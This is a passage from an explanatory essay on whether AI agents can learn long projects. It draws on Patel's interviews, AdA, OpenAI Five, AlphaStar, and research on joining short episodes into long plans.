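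A comment can convey only reasons that someone can put into words. Patel's saxophone students have a skill they can't describe, and he has a similar problem when he writes essays with a model. Its suggestions become good after he has rewritten about four paragraphs, but what it picked up about his style is gone by the end of the session. Mowshowitz would start the next session with a collection of similar exercises, so that the new instance would have examples of Patel's taste and wouldn't need a description. This could work for any skill whose results are saved in a file, such as editing or programming, but much less well for the saxophone.

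Agents also have to use their notes well. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that Claude's trouble with the video game *Pokémon* seemed to come mostly from how it used its memory system. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite failure in the model Kimi K2.5, which treats notes at the start of its context window as important even when they are irrelevant to the task. The essay nevertheless predicts that better notes and summaries will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" without any theoretical breakthrough.

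### Splitting the job

Patel wants an AI that can do his company's taxes, which means finding receipts on websites, emailing people for invoices and filing the forms. He expected progress to be slow because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replies that a developer can split the job into parts, such as finding one receipt or getting through one menu, and train the agent on each part with immediate feedback.

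Checking each part also makes the finished agent more reliable. Suppose a job has 100 parts and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time. It then has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent corrects those, the chance that any mistake remains falls to about 10%.

This works for taxes because an accountant can tell whether a receipt is the right one without waiting for the tax office. In an election campaign, nobody may know whether a speech in March was a good idea until the votes are counted, and perhaps not even then. Patel adds that a developer can't run the same campaign a thousand times to find out which action helped. He thinks the difficulty of repeating tasks has slowed progress even on ordinary computer use, where results are easy to check. For example, Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase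 on its website.

### How short tasks can teach learning

However an agent carries a job forward, it has to be good at learning while it works. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) showed in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that very short episodes can teach a simple form of this. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world. In many of the tasks, AdA had to find out which objects to bring together. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close. The simulator often hid these rules, and a wrong combination could lead to a dead end.

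Each trial lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the simulator reset the world. AdA had one to six trials at the same task and kept its memory between them, then lost that memory and began another task. The longest training episode therefore lasted four minutes. Training ran for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play if each step was one observation, at 7.5 observations a second.

Repeated trials reward an agent for experimenting. Suppose a safe method earns 2 points in every trial, while experimenting earns nothing in the first trial but uncovers a method that earns 5 points in each later one. In an episode with one trial, the safe method wins by 2 points to 0. With six trials, experimenting wins by 25 to 12. In this type of training, called meta-reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for weights that maximise the expected value of

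R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k

where R_j is the reward in trial j and k is the number of trials. The average is over many different tasks. Since the weights stay the same during an episode, the agent can improve from one trial to the next only by using its memory. And because DeepMind drew the tasks from a pool of 25 billion, AdA could not do well by memorising answers. The training program also selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time, which worked much better than choosing them at random.

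The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks without changing its weights, and it improved with further trials on more than 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved at about the same rate as human players, though the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different combinations in its first trials, then carried out the right one more efficiently in later trials. By the eighth trial, it was nearly as good as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

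Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did clearly better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million. But AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which it had to use one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

The length of the training episodes mattered too. When trained on episodes of at most six trials, AdA stopped improving after 13 trials. The team then raised the maximum to 24 trials, or 16 minutes, and lengthened the agent's memory to match. With these changes, AdA kept improving in episodes of more than 30 minutes. More memory without longer episodes didn't help, because the agent had not been trained to use it.

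AdA therefore kept learning for about twice as long as its longest training episodes. This supports the third position, but going from an eight-hour episode to six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, would take a factor of 125. AdA's world also reset at the start of each trial, so its mistakes never carried over to later trials the way a project manager's mistakes carry over to later work.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) later provided a much simpler version of AdA's world and training method, so researchers can run training for longer than would be feasible with AdA. In November 2025, Google published a different design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly in response to new input while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope, a model built this way, beat a standard model on language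 and common-sense reasoning tests. But Hope is tiny by current standards, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

### Long experience in text

Language models start with an advantage that AdA lacked, because their pretraining text already describes a great deal of long human experience. For example, letters between two business partners might cover the ten years from a generous promise to the lawsuit that followed, and a model can read them all in one go and connect the two events. Project archives can also preserve such connections.

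Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that language models have a "wonderful prior" over the tasks people care about. Earlier game-playing agents made almost no progress at first because they had to discover the basics of how their world worked. A language model can already do simple versions of many tasks, so it earns some reward from the start and can build on that.

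Software work leaves the best records for an AI to learn from. Amodei says a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context window. He adds that Claude Code users rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replies that the code serves as an external memory, and he doesn't know how many other jobs have one. For the job of Patel's video editor, Amodei would let the AI study earlier interviews, past edits and audience reactions, and question Patel and his staff. The AI would then know which cuts the editor made, but it would learn the reasons only if somebody remembered them and told it.

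Reed objects that for most other work, text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Patel points out that there is no large collection of recordings of people using computers. Histories are also skewed, because authors write more books about famous companies than about ones that closed after a year, and they often work out the reasons for a decision after they know the result. A model trained on them could learn what successful founders say about their choices without learning which choices usually work.

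### What Amodei and Douglas predicted

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He isn't certain, but he expects these methods to get a large part of the way there. Separately, he saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI with six months on the job would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years, but called this a hunch, at about 50/50. Anthropic's business depends on such progress, so his confidence is weak evidence on its own.

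People outside Anthropic hold similar views. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, according to Transformer. But like Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, sees the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck.

Like Millidge, Patel asks why companies pay to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel, if they are close to having a human-like learner. Amodei answers that the purpose is to train models on a broad range of tasks. GPT-1, an early language model, was trained on a narrow set of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and did much better. AdA's results with the larger task pool fit this answer. But broad training can also improve a model by leaving fewer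 tasks that are new to it. Patel wrote in June 2026 that the recent gains came mainly from more and better data, and that it was unclear whether models had become much better at learning from each training example.

Douglas made the boldest forecast, predicting on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By October 2026, there was little sign of this. In May, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) described a growing sense that this was one of the areas where AI was furthest behind people. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still discussed it as something to come in August, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still found it lacking in October.

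Researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) write in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that the field has long assumed, often without saying so, that a lifelong learner should perform nearly as well as a model trained on all its tasks together. An agent that keeps good notes and forgets what it no longer needs would fail that standard but might still satisfy an employer. Amodei thinks AI can achieve most of what he predicts without continual learning, so his main claim doesn't depend on Douglas's forecast.

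## What OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned from parallel play

AdA's trials lasted only seconds, but two earlier systems learned much longer games, in which a bad opening decision can lose a player the match. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in April 2019, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II* later that year. Both systems are small and old by current standards, but their developers described in unusual detail how they became skilled within months through enormous amounts of parallel play.

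In *Dota 2*, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero who grows stronger by gathering gold and experience, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go.

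Five played a reduced version of the game. It knew 17 of the 117 heroes, and simple hand-written programs bought its equipment.

### The training loop

OpenAI trained Five by self-play. One network with 159 million weights controlled all five heroes, through five copies that each kept their own memory. In 80% of games, the newest version played against itself. In the other 20%, it played an older version, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. Training ran as a continuous loop:

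1. Machines play a very large number of games at once. They run each game at half speed, because this lets them run slightly more than twice as many.
2. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, each machine sends a record of those steps to the training computers and carries on with the same game.
3. The training computers cut the records into windows of 16 steps, which is about two seconds of play. They draw windows at random and combine up to 2.9 million steps in one batch.
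4. Each chip calculates a change to the weights from its share of the batch. The system averages these changes, much as Hinton describes, and applies the result.
5. About once a minute, the playing machines fetch the latest weights and continue their games with them.

At half speed, a 45-minute game took 90 minutes, so roughly 90 successive versions of the network each played a part of it.

Two parts of the system connected the two-second windows to the rest of a 45-minute game. One was a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updated at every step and carried through the whole game. The other was a value function. When a record ended before the later rewards had arrived, the algorithm replaced them with the value function's estimate for the last position.

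Five learned to predict the winner in a similar way. A 45-minute game produces about 79 records, and only the last includes the result. For that record, the algorithm used the actual result as the training target, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For each earlier record, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of that record. If the network learns from final records that a team with no defences left nearly always loses, it can then learn which positions half a minute earlier lead to that situation, and so on back towards the opening.

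Berner and colleagues found that these predictions became reasonably accurate. Eighteen minutes into the first game against the champions, Five's network estimated its chance of winning at 95%, and Five won about 20 minutes later.

### How far ahead Five planned

The developers also had to decide how much a distant reward should count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a number slightly below 1, called the discount factor and written γ. Berner and colleagues define the planning horizon as

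H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, this gives 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds. They report 180 seconds, and the difference comes from rounding γ. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight falls quickly. A reward exactly one horizon away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

| Planning horizon | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
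|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4% | 0.00003% |
| 6 minutes | 19% | 0.06% |
| 12 minutes | 43% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 47% |

To test whether longer horizons helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank towards the top of that range. The researchers conclude that the algorithm could link actions to rewards that came thousands of steps later.

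OpenAI Five began training with a horizon of one minute and ended with a horizon of 14 minutes. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game, with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five, even though a win 45 minutes away had almost no direct effect on how the algorithm judged an opening move during Rerun's training.

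Rerun could still learn good openings because OpenAI rewarded many things besides winning. Each hero earned 5 points when the team won and 6 when it destroyed one of the enemy's barracks. A hero who collected 1,000 gold also earned 6. The system then adjusted these numbers, for example by subtracting what the other team had earned. The developers chose the rewards at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game. They knew that gold collected in the fifth minute helps a team win in the fortieth, so Five did not have to learn this from wins and losses alone.

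In a smaller experiment, the team removed these extra rewards, rewarded only winning and set the horizon to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated at about 100. On the same scale, the version that beat the champions was rated 254, and a gap of about 8 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. The agent played the opening less effectively than the late game, where it had learned to coordinate fights, as one would expect if learning spreads backwards from the result. An agent can therefore learn a good deal from only the final result of a long game, but OpenAI did not show that this could produce a champion.

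It is also hard to tell how much of Five's strength came from planning. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* reported that in June 2018, when Five was beating amateurs, OpenAI took this as a sign that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning without fundamental advances. But according to Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019), Five beat the champions mostly by making correct split-second decisions. It chose its targets well in fights, calculated how long its heroes could survive, and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while people typically need about 250 just to respond to something they see.

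*OpenAI's Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had noted that Five tended to favor short-term gains. The essayist Gwern doubted that the match, whose second game lasted 21 minutes, had tested long-term strategy at all, because the champions never put Five under enough pressure.

Five's record in long games is mixed. In August 2018, it lost two games to professional teams after 46 and 52 minutes. Two months later, it beat another professional team in two games of about 48 minutes each. Together with the gains from longer horizons, these wins suggest that Five could plan over minutes, and perhaps over much of a game. They don't show that planning made it better than the best people.

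### What more copies bought

By April 2019, Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2*, at about 250 years a day, according to OpenAI (2019). At half of normal game speed, that rate requires about 180,000 games running at once. A professional who had played eight hours a day for ten years would have 3.3 years of play, so Five had about 13,500 times as much.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Five, because professionals don't discover everything themselves. Smerity points out in *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* that human strategies often start in amateur matches, and that millions of players share the work of finding them. Between 500,000 and 1,000,000 people were typically online in *Dota 2*. If all of them were in ten-player games, they produced between 137 and 274 years of play a day, about as much as Five. Human players also pooled their experience,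 but each needed only a tiny part of it first-hand.

Adding copies sped up Five's training, but by less than the increase in copies. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues increased the batch from about 123,000 steps to 983,000, which took eight times as many games and training chips. The agent then reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast. Because it gathered experience eight times as fast, it used 3.2 times as much in total. They estimate that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken about five with the smaller batch.

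These tests covered roughly the first week of training, when the agents were far less skilled than the champions. Larger batches helped more as the agents improved, so copies may help more on harder problems. Patel's prediction that each additional copy adds less was right for this stage, but the tests can't show how fast the returns would diminish later.

Experience also went out of date quickly. In an early version of the system, each machine played a whole game before sending any data. By the time the data reached the training computers, it could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and the weight changes it produced were "often useless or destructive". In later tests, a delay of just a few minutes slowed learning significantly, even though the project took months. Learning also took about twice as long when the algorithm used each record two or three times instead of once.

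A model that learned only after finishing a six-month project would be learning from decisions made by a version of itself six months out of date. OpenAI avoided this problem by updating the weights during the game, which worked because the value function and the extra rewards provided something to learn from every half-minute. How old the data can be also depends partly on the algorithm. AlphaStar used each record twice and corrected for the record having come from an older version.

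Running more copies could not shorten each game either. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and discarded work. Rerun took two months, enough time for about 960 consecutive 90-minute games. If an AI needed 960 successive six-month projects to reach a similar level, it would take 480 years. A language model might need far fewer, because it starts out knowing much more than Rerun did and can begin learning before a project ends.

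OpenAI's runs also provide some evidence about learning things in order. The team kept Five's existing skills through more than twenty major changes to the network and the game. One late change added Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. Five coped with it, but Rerun's skill began to fall when it had the item from the start. The developers suspect that the item made rewards too unpredictable for an agent that had not yet learned to value the whole team's success.

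Easier versions of a task could also make a hard skill learnable. Roshan, a powerful monster, killed the early agents so reliably that they would have learned never to approach him. OpenAI therefore randomized his health in each training game, so some agents met a version they could beat.

A longer training history was no advantage in itself, though. Rerun became stronger than Five with about a fifth of the computation because it trained in the finished game from the beginning. Five had trained through ten months of changes and plateaued at a lower skill level.

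### How people beat Five

Beating one professional team doesn't show that an agent can handle everything people might try. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, fully expected somebody to find a trick strategy that Five would struggle with. OpenAI let the public look for one from 18 to 21 April, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play began. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, it played about 459 games before its first loss. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the players who beat Five held the game's highest rank.

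The first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Another team won ten games in a row with much the same plan each time. Its players avoided big fights and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They killed Five's computer-controlled soldiers before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are near. They also used invisibility, which ONE Esports says Five had not yet properly figured out, to escape and to attack buildings.

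Five's training probably contained few games like these. Berner and colleagues describe Five as relying heavily on large group battles, and it always trained against itself or its earlier versions. If none of them avoided fights in this way, 45,000 years of play would contain little practice against a team that did. This weakens the argument that many copies meet far more situations than one person does. Copies meet more situations only if their surroundings vary enough, and a thousand copies of one player may mostly face that player's habits.

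Human teams could also learn from one game to the next and change their plan after a single defeat. OpenAI had switched off Five's learning during the event, so a team that found a weakness could use it again. Turning learning back on might not have helped much, because ten lost games provide about 200,000 steps, which is 7% of the largest batch OpenAI used for a single update to the weights.

Still, fewer than 1 in 100 of the teams that tried to beat Five ever won. Its losses show what its training had left out, but people could rarely exploit those gaps in four days. A longer event would have better tested how often they could.

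### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind addressed the lack of varied opponents directly. In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies that can include hundreds of units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. AlphaStar played the full game, under limits on its speed and view of the map that a professional player had approved. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions.

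In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. To explain why, they describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft for the first time, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage it from trying again. It would be extremely unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance, because that takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps.

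After training only to imitate human games, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues compared agents in a simplified version of the training, using a scale on which a player that never acts is rated 0. Agents that used human games in every way the team had devised reached 1,540, while agents without any human data reached 149. Much of what parallel play achieved therefore depended on strategies that people had worked out over years.

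DeepMind then set up a league of agents for reinforcement learning. Self-play can go round in circles, as when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that practises only against its latest version may therefore forget how to beat an old one. The league had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races (sides with different units), played against themselves and all past players in the league. They met the opponents that gave them the most trouble more often.
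- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. They could win with a narrow trick, and the main agents then had to learn to counter it.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The system regularly saved copies of these agents as fixed opponents, and by the end the league contained almost 900 players. In the simplified tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The main exploiters won less often later in the full training run, which suggests the main agents had become harder to exploit, at least for other AI agents.

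Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 16,000 games at a time. Vinyals and colleagues give no total in years, but a rough estimate from their figures is about 1,100 years of play per agent, or some 60 million ten-minute games. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used each step twice, and steps were on average 0.37 seconds of play apart.

AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so a win counted as much for the first action as for the last. This makes AlphaStar a better example than OpenAI Five of learning from the final result, but human strategies also guided its agents, which in some games earned extra rewards for following a strategy taken from human play.

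AlphaStar also had help in training that real work rarely offers. Its value function, which estimated how the game was going, could see what the opponent saw, although the agent itself could not. In one test, AlphaStar won 82% of its games when trained with this information and 22% without it. Someone learning to negotiate normally has no teacher who can see what the other side is thinking and report how the talks are going.

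DeepMind tested the final agents in anonymous online games, 30 for each race. Their ratings for the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, all in the top league and above 99.8% of ranked players. This is excellent but not superhuman, since Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project, had a higher rating of about 6,336.

These games can't show whether people would have learned to beat AlphaStar, because DeepMind hid its identity from opponents. In an earlier round of tests, players identified AlphaStar's account after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the round. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. A preliminary version won ten games against two professionals in December 2018, and another prototype then lost a follow-up game to one of them. That prototype had a more limited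 view of the game, so its loss is very weak evidence that the professional had learned AlphaStar's habits.

### Every game ran to its end

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show that an AI can learn to play at or near the level of the best people from a huge number of complete episodes gathered in parallel. Neither learned from short episodes. Five's algorithm used two-second windows, but these came from games that continued until somebody won, so the data from minute 40 reflected the consequences of decisions made in minute 5.

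Suppose OpenAI had stopped every game after ten minutes. The total experience could still have been 45,000 years, but no copy would have attacked an enemy base late in a game, and hardly any would have seen a win. Five could have learned to collect gold quickly, because OpenAI rewarded it for gold, but it could not have learned whether its way of collecting gold led to a win in minute 40. Starting some games in the middle might fill this gap, but neither team tested whether an agent trained only on fragments could match one trained on whole games.

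Games also make complete episodes unusually easy to repeat. When Five lost, OpenAI had used up only some computation, and a new game began at once with the same rules. A company that wanted to train an AI to run restaurants this way would have to open thousands of them and let many fail. The rules of *Dota 2* changed occasionally, and OpenAI could continue training after each update, including one eight days before the match with the champions. But restaurants' customers and competitors change all the time, often in response to what the company does.

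Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any continuous contest between two teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Most long projects don't qualify because they have no opposing team, agreed score or trustworthy simulator. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

Each game also began with no old promises, grudges or debts, and AlphaStar played anonymously, so it couldn't build a reputation. An agent could reveal a weakness in one game without facing an opponent who remembered it in the next. Five had never trained against opponents who could remember earlier games, but the team that beat it ten times in a row did remember them.

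## Can a long plan be learned from short pieces?

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways of joining fragments of experience. One passes estimates of success backward from later situations to earlier ones, and the other combines the best parts of different attempts. Both can produce a plan longer than any episode the learner has seen, as long as the fragments cover every part of the plan and the learner can tell where one fragment continues another. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind tried to train a champion on fragments of games.

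### Passing value backward

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for one situation towards the estimate for the situation that follows it. If V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next situation, r is any reward earned on the way, γ is the discount factor and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a learner gives a half-finished project a 20% chance of success. It takes one step, earns nothing yet, and arrives in a situation that it rates at 70%. With α = 0.5 and no discount, the first estimate rises to 45%. The learner has corrected itself without waiting for the project to end, much as OpenAI Five did with its short windows.

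Suppose a project has five stages: planning, design, building, testing and delivery. Each episode covers one stage, and the only reward is 1 for finishing stage five. All estimates start at 0, α is 1 and there is no discount. In each update, the algorithm takes one episode from every stage and adjusts its estimates using the estimates from the previous update.

| Updates so far | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
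|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After five updates, the estimate for stage one is correct, although no instance has been through more than one stage. The algorithm can run all five updates on the same recorded episodes in a fraction of a second, and if it works from the last stage to the first, one pass is enough.

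The same rule lets a learner combine parts of different attempts, which is called trajectory stitching. Suppose one team builds a working prototype in two weeks and then takes nine weeks to launch the product. Another team takes six weeks to build a prototype but launches three weeks later. A learner that treats the two prototypes as the same situation can plan to build like the first team and launch like the second. That should take five weeks, compared with eleven and nine for the original projects, even though nobody has ever done it.

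But the two prototypes may differ. If the first team was quick because it skipped the testing, its prototype may have so many faults that nobody could launch it in three weeks. Stitching works only if the description of the situation includes everything about the past that still matters, and "the prototype works" leaves most of that out.

### Starting in the middle

The five-stage calculation relied on episodes being able to start at any stage. If every episode instead starts at stage one and ends when that stage does, and stage five can only be reached by completing the first four, no episode includes a delivery. The estimates in the table then stay at 0, even after a billion episodes.

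*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) reports on an agent trained to simplify descriptions of mathematical groups by applying a fixed set of moves. In some runs, each attempt ended after 200 or 400 moves, so the agent could never solve a problem that needed more moves than the limit, however many attempts it made. But too high a limit could slow training considerably.

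One way round this is a relay, in which each instance picks up the project where the last one stopped. Each episode is short, but the project still takes as long as it would with one instance. A developer who wants many instances to practise stage five at once needs many projects that have already reached it.

A software project is easy to restart from a saved point. The developer saves the code and the database at the end of stage four, makes a thousand copies, and lets a thousand instances try to finish from there. A developer can also copy the messages two friends have exchanged, but can't return the friends to the day before they quarrelled. Similarly, a company that has raised its prices can't return to the market as it was before its competitors reacted.

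An instance can, however, join client relationships already under way, and a firm with a thousand clients has relationships of every age. But if the way the AI handles a client's first year tends to produce a kind of second year that the firm's staff rarely had, it will learn little from those relationships about how to handle that second year.

### Pieces that hide the answer

Short pieces of experience can cover every stage of a task and still not reveal the right choice. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the independent researchers Nidadala and Guthi, constructs small tasks where this happens with fixed-length pieces. In the simplest, an agent first chooses left or right. Both choices lead into the same corridor, and the agent learns only at the far end that left earns 1 and right earns 0. If the learner sees only pieces of the corridor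 that leave out the first choice, they look identical whichever way the agent went, so more of them can't help.

In a second task, the agent can take 1 point or nothing at each step. Taking any points brings a single large penalty, which comes after the end of the piece that the learner scores. With a piece length of 10, the agent has eleven chances to take a point. If the penalty is 100, taking every point leaves it with −89, while taking none leaves it with 0. A learner that counts only the rewards within each piece will always prefer to take the points. Similarly, a sales team that pressures customers into signing up could have good results every month until those customers cancel.

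Nidadala and Guthi prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In the corridor example, they had to assume that the learner sees neither the agent's first choice nor any record of it. Recording the choice in each piece, for example with the note "went left", would solve the problem. The second failure happens only if the learner ignores everything after the piece ends. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by adding an estimate of what comes later, but the estimate can be right only if the situation shows whether the agent has taken any points.

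### Errors that build up

Even when every fragment is available and nothing is hidden, joining many of them can fail in practice. Each update copies an estimate that may be slightly wrong, and the next update copies the result. If every update overstates the value by 0.01, the error is 0.05 after five stages and 1 after 100, which is as large as the reward itself.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested this with a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The training data covered the states evenly, so this was the favourable case in which episodes can begin anywhere. One learner passed value back a single step at a time, and another passed it back 64 steps at a time. On the longest lock, the first learner had to pass value back about 4,096 times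 and the second 64 times.

The one-step learner's success fell faster than the other learner's as the lock grew. Its individual updates fitted about as well, but its estimates were much less accurate, and the error increased with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates didn't help much.

The researchers then used four difficult tasks with simulated robots. In one, a robot arm had to put eight cubes in their places. In two others, it had to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out by pressing buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to get through a giant maze. The learners had no practice of their own and learned only from recordings, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The largest set of recordings had a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount. The programs that produced the recordings had no information about the test goals and, for example,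 pressed buttons in arbitrary order, so a learner had to assemble a solution from behaviour that was not aimed at it.

On the puzzle with 20 buttons, three of the methods achieved these success rates:

| Recorded steps | Value passed back 1 step at a time | Value passed back 25 steps at a time | SHARSA (25 steps, with subgoals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
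| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The researchers designed SHARSA, which picks a subgoal 25 steps ahead and uses a second policy to reach it. The one-step method did not improve with a thousand times more data. With a billion steps, it reached only one of the five test goals. For that method at least, more total experience did not make up for the length of the task.

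Using fewer joins didn't solve every task. With eight cubes, no method succeeded more than 27% of the time on the largest dataset, and SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% to 21% as the data grew from 100 million steps to a billion. Park and colleagues had also made the tasks easier to learn from than real ones by giving the learners exact positions instead of camera images and checking that the data covered what the tasks required.

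The horizon-reduction methods that did best here needed longer pieces, so their success is not evidence that short pieces are enough. A learner can pass value back 25 steps at once only if its recordings contain those 25 steps in a row. The 64-step learner could not use the lock's single-step data. By analogy, a six-month project of 1,000 working hours breaks into 1,000 fragments if episodes last an hour, but only 25 if they last a working week. On this evidence, the week-long episodes would be much safer to join, even with the same total experience.

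The result may be too pessimistic for learners that can act. If such a learner overrates a bad plan, it can try the plan, observe the failure and correct its estimate, which an offline learner can't do.

### Do longer plans need more data?

In theory, long plans need not require much more experience than short ones. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of samples a learner needs must grow as some power of the planning horizon. Wang and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), showing that the number can grow only with the logarithm of the horizon. If the number were exactly proportional to the logarithm, a 10,000-step task would need four times as many samples as a 10-step task.

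The theorem by Wang and colleagues applies only to tasks with few enough situations to list in a table, which rules out most real jobs. They also scale the rewards so that a whole episode is worth between 0 and 1, whatever its length. Without this scaling, a longer task would be harder simply because more reward was at stake. The theorem concerns complete episodes. It implies that a learner may not need many more episodes when they are long, but it doesn't imply that short episodes would be enough.

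Wang and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict the robot experiments. They asked what the best possible algorithm could do, while Park and colleagues tested the algorithms people use with neural networks. Park and colleagues cite theoretical work as a reason to think someone may yet overcome the problem.

### Language models trained on shorter tasks

Ideally, an agent trained on short tasks would also succeed at long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this horizon generalization. It gives health care as an example of a field where the need for long recordings rules out some uses of reinforcement learning.

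Many language-model agents learn from a single score for the whole attempt. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that spreading that score over more decisions does not reveal which of them mattered. Temporal-difference methods also become less effective when an early choice has effects only many turns later.

Rewarding intermediate stages can help a great deal. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) compared two ways of training a model with 1.5 billion weights on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. With a standard method called GRPO, which compares whole attempts, the model succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks and 53.5% of long ones. With credit for reaching milestones, it succeeded on 96.8% of short tasks and 92.9% of long ones. However, a milestone must lead towards the goal, and somebody must be able to recognise when it has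 been reached, which is easier for finding the right object in a simulated kitchen than for earning a colleague's trust.

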